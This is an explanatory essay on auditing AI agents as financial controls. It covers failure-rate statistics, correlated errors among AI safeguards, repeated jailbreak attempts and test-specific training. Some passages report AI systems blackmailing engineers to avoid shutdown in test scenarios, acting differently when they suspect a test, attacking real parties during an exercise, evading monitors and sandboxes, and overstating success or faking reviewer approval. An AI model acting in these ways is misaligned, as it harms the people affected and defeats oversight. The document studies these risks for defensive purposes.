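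For the payments agent, a forecast like this could show a difference that a count of passes would miss. Two agents might both pass all 3,000 tests, and so have the same zero-failure bound, even though the first never had more than a one-in-a-billion chance of making an improper payment on any request and the second had a one-in-50 chance on several.

The forecasts depend heavily on the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues tested them only up to about 1,000 times the size of the original sample, and assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests. An auditor would find it hard to accept a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten as proof of a low failure rate. But it could be a good reason to reject an agent, or to test some kinds of request much more thoroughly.

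### Why the tolerable rate depends on the harm

Applying the 5 per cent tolerable rate from audit sampling to an AI agent would be a mistake. The PCAOB explains that a deviation does not necessarily cause a misstatement, because a payment without the required signature may still be valid. A 5 per cent tolerable rate therefore usually means a much lower rate of actual errors, whereas in the tests of the payments agent every failure is an improper payment.

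The company can instead work backwards from the loss it is prepared to accept:

tolerable rate = acceptable loss a year ÷ (improper requests a year × average loss per failure)

If it will accept an average loss of $100,000 a year from 5,000 improper requests, the tolerable rate and the number of tests vary enormously with the size of the payments:

| Average loss per failure | Tolerable failure rate | Clean independent tests needed (95% confidence) |
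|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5% | 59 |
| $20,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| $20 million | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The average loss may understate the risk in the last case. At one failure in a million, the company would lose $20 million about once in 200 years, but a low average is little help if a single loss of that size would bankrupt it. A bank has capital to absorb losses above its VaR, but an aircraft has no equivalent reserve. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours implies about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

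When the tolerable rate is too low to test, the company can often reduce the harm instead. If a coded limit sends every payment above $20,000 to a manager, the middle row of the table applies instead of the last, and the company needs about 3,000 clean tests of the agent rather than 3 million. Larger payments would then depend on the manager, whose failure rate the company should also measure.

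## Whether failures are independent or can be provoked

If the payments agent misses 5 per cent of improper requests and the manager misses 5 per cent of improper payments, only 0.25 per cent would get past both if their failures were independent. But a forged invoice good enough to fool the agent may also fool the manager, and a fraudster who discovers this will send more like it. The risk to the company from a 5 per cent failure rate therefore depends on why the safeguard fails.

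### Random, systematic and provoked failures

Safety engineers call it a random failure when a relay sticks after years of use. Identical relays wear out at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from a large number of them. Adding a second relay also gives protection, because the two seldom stick at the same time.

Apple's screening tool had a systematic failure, so a second copy would have missed "SIS DOO" too. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can eliminate.

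A provoked failure is one that somebody causes on purpose. The flaw may be an ordinary design fault, but an attacker controls how often it causes a failure. Suppose the agent mishandles one improper request in 10,000 because of an unusual invoice layout. With 5,000 improper requests a year, this would happen by chance about once every two years. A fraudster who knows about the layout can use it on every invoice.

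### Failure targets for software

IEC 61508, the safety standard for electronic systems, sets numerical targets for protective functions such as an emergency shutdown. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces the standard's four bands of targets, called safety integrity levels. The first column of figures applies to functions that a plant needs no more than about once a year, and the second to those it needs more often.

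| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The payments agent would belong in the second column, since it gets an improper request every couple of hours. To reach even level 1, it would have to make less than one improper payment in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. That means paying fewer than one in about 57,000 improper requests, but 3,000 tests without a failure can show only that the rate is below one in 1,000.

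Engineers can work out hardware's failure rate from records of how often each part wears out, but software has no such records. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the standard published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), says that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still lets engineers claim that a function has met its target if they have met all the standard's requirements. These requirements cover, for example, how programmers structure and check their code, and become stricter at higher levels.

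A claim that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands can therefore rest mainly on how carefully people built it. The IEC bases its requirements on industrial experience and judgement. Nobody has comparable experience linking a model's training method to a failure rate, so an AI developer can't yet justify a failure rate this way.

Makers of medical software can't avoid work by claiming that their software is unlikely to fail, because IEC 62304 sets the probability of failure at 1 when they classify it. The current version of the standard consists of the 2006 edition and *Amendment 1* from 2015, which lets manufacturers take account of risk controls outside the software when they classify it. If a fault in an infusion pump's software could deliver a fatal dose, for example, a separate mechanical limit on the flow could put the software in a lower class.

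The assumption makes the manufacturer ask what would protect the patient if the program failed, without predicting that it always will. A company could ask the same question about its payments agent, and might find that only the payment cap and the manager would still offer protection. The second edition of IEC 62304 was still a committee draft in mid-2026, and IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that publication may slip to 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three safety classes with two levels.

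Nuclear regulators accept numerical reliability claims for software but limit them. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong justification, the claim should be no better than about three failures in ten demands, which gives the software hardly any credit. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, tells assessors to treat claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution".

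The task force says its positions also apply to machine learning. Those positions require, among other things, that engineers can trace code to its requirements and verify that the code meets them. That condition would be hard to meet with a language model, however well the model performed in tests.

### Which kind of failure a model's lapses are

A model's parameters do not wear out. If a frozen model pays a forged invoice, the cause lies in its training, its instructions or the software around it, and the same invoice will probably cause the error again. Under Rausand's definition, the failure is therefore systematic. Because of random sampling, the agent might pay the invoice on only three runs out of 100, but that 3 per cent chance also results from the design and stays the same until someone changes the model or its settings.

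Systematic failures can still have a rate. Littlewood and Strigini treat a program's failures as random, even if the program never changes, because nobody can predict when the inputs that trigger them will arrive. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its inputs, just as a spam filter's error rate depends on both the filter and the mail it receives.

Both nuclear documents allow statistical testing as evidence but still limit what anyone may claim. A similar approach would make sense for a trained model, probably with a less ambitious limit than one in 10,000, because developers have less evidence of how they built it.

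If independent checks find a significant number of faults in a safety system, ONR also requires the operator to correct them, re-examine the whole production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence. This rule would be demanding for AI developers. A developer that trains its model to refuse one successful attack has corrected one fault, but it has not shown why training left that fault in the model or how many similar ones remain.

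### When a second safeguard earns credit

Chemical engineers rely on several safeguards, or layers of protection, to stop a leak or an explosion. Rausand gives four criteria for a layer:

- It is specific, meaning that its purpose is to prevent one hazardous event or limit the consequences.
- It is independent if the plant can show that no common cause could disable both it and another layer for which the plant claims credit.
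- It is dependable, because its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures.
- It is auditable, so that people can regularly check that it still works.

Suppose a tank has an automatic level control and a separate overfill alarm. If both rely on the same sensor, the alarm is not independent, because a stuck sensor would disable both.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) adds that a layer is independent only if the event that starts the accident does not impair it. It also requires access security and management of change. Management of change would be difficult for a hosted model that its vendor can alter without notice.

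These criteria affect how the company should count alignment training. If the company is guarding against a forged invoice misleading the agent, the training has already failed once that happens. The company can treat the training as making such events rarer, but it should count as layers only the safeguards that would still work after the agent has been misled. The payment cap qualifies if the agent can't change it. A second model that reads the same invoice may not qualify, because it would also read any hidden instruction.

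In the usual form of this analysis, a plant gets no credit for a protection layer that depends on another. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* calls this pessimistic when the layer still reduces the risk somewhat, but calls assuming full independence too optimistic. The company could give such a layer partial credit if it knew how often its safeguards fail together.

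### The arithmetic of layering

The figure the company needs is the second safeguard's miss rate on the cases that the first one missed. With 5,000 improper requests a year and a first safeguard that misses 5 per cent, the results are:

| Share of the first safeguard's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Improper payments a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 12 or 13 |
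| 25% | 1.25% | about 62 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 125 |
| 100% (identical failures) | 5% | 250 |

Two safeguards could each miss 5 per cent of improper payments when tested alone on ordinary cases, even if the second misses half of what the first lets through. The company would then make ten times as many improper payments as it would if the safeguards failed independently.

The company can measure how much the two safeguards' failures overlap by testing the second on the cases the first got wrong. If the first misses 5 per cent of 3,000 tests, there are 150 such cases. If it misses 0.1 per cent, there are only three, so the better the first safeguard is, the harder it is to show what the second adds.

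Researchers have measured similar overlaps between AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. In a main set of ten judges, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. For two safeguards with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation ρ between their misses:

share missed by both = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

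With *m* at 5 per cent and ρ at 0.21, both safeguards miss about 1.25 per cent of cases, five times the figure if their failures were independent. The effect is much larger for better safeguards. If each misses one case in 1,000, both would miss one in a million if their failures were independent, but a correlation of 0.21 raises that to about one in 4,700. At this correlation, the second safeguard always misses at least 21 per cent of what the first lets through, so it cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of about five.

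The judges graded answers and did not look for fraud, so the company's own correlation could be higher or lower. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, even when the judges came from different providers. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when they ignored the judges' shared errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern for multiple-choice questions, measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture. A reviewer from another vendor should therefore help somewhat, though less than a buyer might hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models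 become more capable. Harder questions explain little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Using a different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort, and using the two kinds in sequence gained little. Some of these shared "errors" may reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades. Other possible causes are shared training and a tendency to read the grading rules too literally, but the data do not distinguish between these causes.

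Nuclear engineers commissioned separate teams to write programs for the same task, but the teams could still make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest parts. The task force therefore doesn't let a plant simply multiply the failure rates of two such programs, and it bars anyone from using four systems that each fail one time in ten in place of one that fails one time in 10,000. Similarly, ONR says that a group of low-integrity control systems in one accident sequence should get credit for stopping no more than about nine failures in ten.

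The regulators prefer safeguards that work from different information. For example, one system might shut down a reactor because of its temperature and another because of its pressure. Where the most important functions need diverse safety systems and one is computer-based, ONR also expects another to use no computer. For a change of bank details, the equivalent might be a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file. A forged invoice can mislead both the agent and a reviewer model, but it does not change the number on file.

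### Many copies of one model

Even if a company has only one AI safeguard, its failures can be correlated with those at other companies, because many may use the same model. Suppose 200 companies receive the same forged invoice, and each has a clerk with an independent 1 per cent chance of paying it. On average two will pay, and the chance that more than ten do is less than one in 100,000.

Suppose all 200 companies use copies of one agent that always pays the same 1 per cent of such forgeries and rejects the rest. Each forgery still gets two payments on average, but no company pays 99 of every 100 forgeries, and all 200 pay the other. Random sampling or different instructions would make the outcome less extreme. Still, a bank or insurer that covers many of these companies could face all the losses at once, much as banks' VaR exceptions occurred together in 2008.

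### When someone searches for the failure

An average failure rate is least useful against someone who can keep trying until an attack works, as Willison argues about filters. The company needs to know how much effort the first success takes and how often the attacker can repeat it. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each costs the attacker $1, the first success costs about $10,000 on average. If the same forgery then works on ten invoices of $20,000, the attacker collects $200,000 and makes a profit, even though the safeguard stopped 99.99 per cent of the original attempts.

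The attacker may also be able to practise where the company can't see, by renting access to the same hosted model, testing forged invoices on it and sending the company only the one that works. The company's own instructions and filters may still stop that invoice. Practising on a clerk is harder to hide, because each failed forgery risks a call to the police.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. In a 2025 public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Of their 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 (about 3 per cent) led an agent to break its rules, but nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

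Anthropic published results from a test of strong prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 per cent. The shortfall suggests that attacks succeeded easily against some targets and almost never against others. This is better for the defender than independence would be, but a company that planned for a 4.7 per cent success rate would still badly underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

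External safeguards have done better in some tests. In early 2025 Anthropic put learned filters around a model to block dangerous chemical, biological and similar content. On 10,000 machine-written attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system, and 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it in about a week. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using a single method throughout. In January 2026 the company reported that testers of a newer version had found one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours.

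That is an impressive result, though an attacker who found the weakness could have reused it until Anthropic fixed it.

The results also depend on whether attackers adapt to the safeguard. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works, and a buyer should ask how long skilled people tried to beat it and what they knew about it.

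The effort needed to get past a safeguard is a more informative measure. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general method for obtaining help with biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. These results are for 2025 models, and later ones may resist for longer.

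### How auditors already deal with fraud

Supporters of the first view can reasonably reply that auditors have always dealt with people who look for weak controls, and don't require those controls to be perfect. A dishonest employee can learn which invoices the manager never reads, and two employees can collude to get around a rule that both must sign. The PCAOB's fraud standard, AS 2401, warns that even a properly conducted audit may miss a material fraud.

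Under AS 2401, however, auditors discuss where and how fraud could happen, examine journal entries for signs that managers have overridden controls, and vary their tests so that staff can't predict them. They don't deal with fraud by estimating an average rate. If an auditor finds fraud in a sample, the PCAOB expects a broader inquiry than it would for an honest error. Even if only one invoice in 60 is fraudulent, the auditor needs to know who arranged it and what else they had access to.

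The reply therefore supports using an imperfect AI safeguard against fraud, but not relying on its measured miss rate alone. The company also has to deter attacks and limit how much a successful one can take. It could investigate refused requests as possible attempts, suspend a supplier's account after several refusals, and keep the payment cap outside the agent's control.

The comparison with collusion is weaker when AI systems check each other. A rule that two people must sign works partly because a dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt. Two copies of one model can approve the same forged invoice without colluding, so a company that replaces both signatories with copies of one agent loses most of the rule's protection.

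## Whether test results hold in use

Suppose the payments agent passes 3,000 tests in March and starts work in April. The results are evidence about April only if the company uses the same agent it tested and the agent treats real requests as it treated the test ones. Every test of operating effectiveness depends on these assumptions. They are fairly safe when an auditor samples invoices that a clerk has already processed, because the work is real and the clerk can't go back and improve it. Tests of alignment mostly use invented requests, because genuine attacks are rare and successful ones may go unnoticed.

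### When the model, its instructions or its inputs change

A vendor can suddenly change a hosted model's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, which then began flattering users and urging them to act on impulse. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post by Goodfire, which makes tools for inspecting models' internals, notes that the problem became apparent only from users' reports, despite testing before release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

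Outside testers don't see every version either. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without sending it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI. Anyone relying on AISI's results for an earlier version had to decide whether those results still applied to the new one.

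Safety behaviour can change considerably between versions of a model, in either direction. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The earlier version directly answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions, and the later one answered 5 per cent. Over the same period, the figure for GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 per cent.

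Customers can also weaken a model's alignment by fine-tuning it for their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, harmless set of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. It then gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Newer models may be more robust, but a company that fine-tunes a model has little reason to assume that the vendor's safety results still hold.

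Even if nobody touches the agent, its failure rate can rise when the mix of requests changes:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of requests of each kind × failure rate on that kind)

Suppose the agent fails on 0.1 per cent of improper requests in English and 2 per cent of those in Portuguese. If 1 per cent of the 5,000 improper requests a year are in Portuguese, the company should expect about six improper payments. If it expands into Brazil and the Portuguese share rises to 20 per cent, it should expect 24.

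Companies handle this through change control, in which they record each change, assess it and decide whether to retest before putting it into use. Besides the prompt, configuration and model version that COSO lists, the record for the payments agent would cover its tools, permissions and any filters. As with sanctions screening, the company would also log which combination of these handled each payment. Many vendors let customers stay on a dated version of a model for a while, which gives the company time to test the next one.

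The company should decide in advance what triggers a new test. Obvious triggers include a new model version, an edit to the instructions, and a shift in the agent's results, such as a month in which it refuses half as many requests as usual. Such a drop could mean that fewer requests were fraudulent or that the agent got worse at catching fraud, and the company can't tell which without testing.

Frequent updates leave less evidence for each version of the agent. In a year with four updates, the company uses five versions. If it divides 3,000 tests equally among them, each version gets 600, and finding no failures gives an upper bound on that version's failure rate of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1. Under AS 2201, the auditor's opinion on internal control applies to a single date, so the auditor need not test a control that the company replaced during the year, provided the new one has been running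 long enough to test. But if the auditor also relied on the old control to reduce other audit work, the auditor still needs to test it.

### Approving changes before they happen

The FDA has a more organised method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together.

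A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining a retinal screening system to work with a second brand of camera. The second is a protocol that sets out the data for retraining and testing, the tests, the pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change might affect another. The plan lets the manufacturer release the retrained system without a new application, but only if the system meets the pass marks. Changes outside the plan go through the usual review.

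A company could write a similar plan for its payments agent. The plan might allow a new version from the same vendor if it passes a test of 3,000 improper requests that the vendor has never seen, pays legitimate invoices as reliably as the old version, and then runs alongside the old version for two weeks without making payments. An auditor could review the plan once and afterwards check only that the company had followed it.

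However, such a plan would be less reassuring for a language model than for a retinal scanner. A retinal scanner makes one kind of judgement, so its manufacturer has a good idea of what retraining could damage. After Betley and colleagues' result, nobody can be confident that an update meant to improve a model's coding won't affect its honesty, so the tests would need to cover much more than the behaviour the vendor intended to change.

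Repeated updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If four versions are each just bad enough to have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4).

### Training that improves only the test results

A vendor whose model fails a test will usually train it to do better, and the new score may then exaggerate the improvement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down.

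Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests, but its rate of misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with roughly three times as much of this training it fell to about 1 per cent. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. The researchers call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

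Another kind of training generalised further. In its examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. These examples were quite unlike the test because the model took no actions itself, but they reduced misbehaviour in the test about as much as the largest set of dilemmas did, with one twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best in the audits. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

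The same pattern appeared in models that Anthropic sold. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, Sonnet still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training. A buyer who asked only for Sonnet's blackmail score would have overestimated its alignment.

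Anthropic's training dilemmas were different from the test dilemmas but similar enough in structure to make the score misleading. Keeping the test cases out of the training data, as the draft EU annex on medicines requires, would not have prevented this. An auditor should ask the developer whether it trained on anything resembling the test, and should include some test cases that look nothing like the training data.

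Details that seem irrelevant can also affect test results. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the company calls its payments agent "Ava", it should test the agent under that name, with the instructions and tools it will have at work. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of the misbehaviour in Claude 4 models to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

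In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to believe the opposite, so the admission deserves some weight. However, Lindsey doesn't say how often these problems occur.

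The effect of alignment training also depends on what came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they should behave, then applied the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A vendor's assurance that it aligned the new model the same way as the old one is therefore weak evidence that the two will behave the same.

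Some targeted training works beyond the test it was developed on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The best fixes also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But all ten failures already had good public tests, and a company will often worry about failures that don't. Since some training carries over and some doesn't, a company can't tell from the score on the original test which kind it has.

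### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen passed years of American emissions tests with diesel cars that broke the rules on the road. Its software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to detect when a car was on a test stand, and then turned the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

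Auditors vary their tests so that staff can't predict them, but this helps less if an AI model can recognise tests in general. A model could learn to distinguish tests from real work during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers cheated on emissions tests deliberately.

Test awareness, or evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) that an evaluator was reading it.

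A model can consider that it may be in a test without concluding that it is, or acting on the idea. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower figure from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators inspected Mythos 5.2's internal signals, and an AI judge found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, against 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had listed among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

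Experiments on older models suggest that believing a scenario is a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In its 2025 blackmail tests, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed 55.1 per cent of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent when it said it was in a test. This is only a correlation, since something else about a run could have affected both the model's belief and its behaviour.

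Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's existing tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, attributes the score to the model recognising when it was being tested. To check, Anthropic's researchers identified patterns in the model's internal signals linked to test awareness, suppressed them (a technique called steering) and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though generally no more than earlier Claude models. Recognising the tests therefore explained part of its perfect score, but its alignment had probably improved as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses the case as an example of how interpretability, the study of models' internals, can help with an audit before release.

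A company can work out how much test awareness might matter to its own results. In the worst case, the agent never fails when it suspects a test, so those tests provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of *n* cases, the number of tests that still count is:

informative tests = *n* × (1 − *a*)

For 3,000 clean tests and 5,000 improper requests a year, the results at 95 per cent confidence are:

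| Share of tests in which the agent suspects a test | Tests that still count | Upper bound on failure rate in use | Improper payments a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 43% | 1,710 | 0.18% | 9 |
| 96% | 120 | 2.5% | about 120 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a payments agent. AISI's figure comes from alignment tests, and a forged invoice may look more like ordinary work than those tests did. A model may also behave just as well when it doesn't suspect it is being tested. But passing the tests can't show that, so the company needs other evidence before it uses the first row.

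### When a model mistakes real work for a test

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software.

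Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, and recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

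This seems right for a control. If the payments agent pays a forged invoice in a test because it thinks the money is imaginary, it might make the same mistake with real money.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness was the cause. If they can't agree with full access to the transcripts, a customer is unlikely to identify the cause from a table of scores.

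### Testing the agent at work

Hiding tests among real work makes them harder to recognise. Airport security services test their staff this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags during ordinary shifts. The company could put forged invoices into the agent's normal queue, in the usual formats, with bank accounts that the company controls. It would need only about eight a day to reach 3,000 in a year. The agent would have the same instructions, tools and workload as on any other day.

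The forged invoices would have to be convincing. If they all came from suppliers with no payment history, the agent might not notice the pattern, but a more capable one could use it to recognise them. The finance team shouldn't know which invoices are planted, because they may handle them differently, but somebody has to keep planted payments out of the accounts.

A company can also build tests from past work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. In a simple version, a developer takes a real conversation, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write its own. The payments company could run last quarter's invoices through a new version of the agent before switching to it, and would also see how the update changed the agent's decisions.

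Testing a new agent on past work is more realistic than inventing cases, at least at the start. If the new agent emails a supplier when the old one paid, the records contain no reply to that email. Someone has to make one up, and an unconvincing reply could show the agent that it is being tested. Past work also contains few frauds, and it can't contain kinds that nobody has tried yet. Real invoices may include personal data, so the company would need to control who could see the tests.

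### Monitoring as evidence

Monitoring the agent in use avoids the problem of making tests realistic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2 per cent of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and a similar share contained severe cases of overstating success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. With this many sessions, the margin of sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, assuming the sessions are independent. The larger uncertainty is whether the researchers identified every severe case.

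Auditors would find this kind of evidence familiar because it shows how a control worked on real cases over a period of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main basis for control. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing their authorisation periodically. Utah's prescription pilots already work partly this way.

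Monitoring is slow, though, and the company bears the losses while it collects evidence. The payments agent would take about seven months to receive 3,000 improper requests, and the vendor might replace the model in that time. Monitoring also counts only failures that a person or an automated check detects.

Even a large search of the records can miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others of similar severity. Before relying on a search that found no failures, an auditor should check that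 it covered all the records.

The monitor is also a probabilistic safeguard, and its miss rate may be rising. AISI's tests included a simulated sandbox, which limits what a model can do, and a monitor that checked the model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网, 45 per cent of the escape attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 per cent of all runs, so about 16 per cent of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

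Reading the model's reasoning would help, but models increasingly don't need to write it down. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI's research in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than the researchers had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, although it says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly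 understood.

A payments company has an advantage here because it can check what happened to the money. Suppliers complain when they don't get paid, and a monthly comparison with their statements would reveal many diverted payments without anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning. Few other uses of AI produce such a good independent record. If an agent writes a misleading summary for a manager, there may be no one outside the company to complain.

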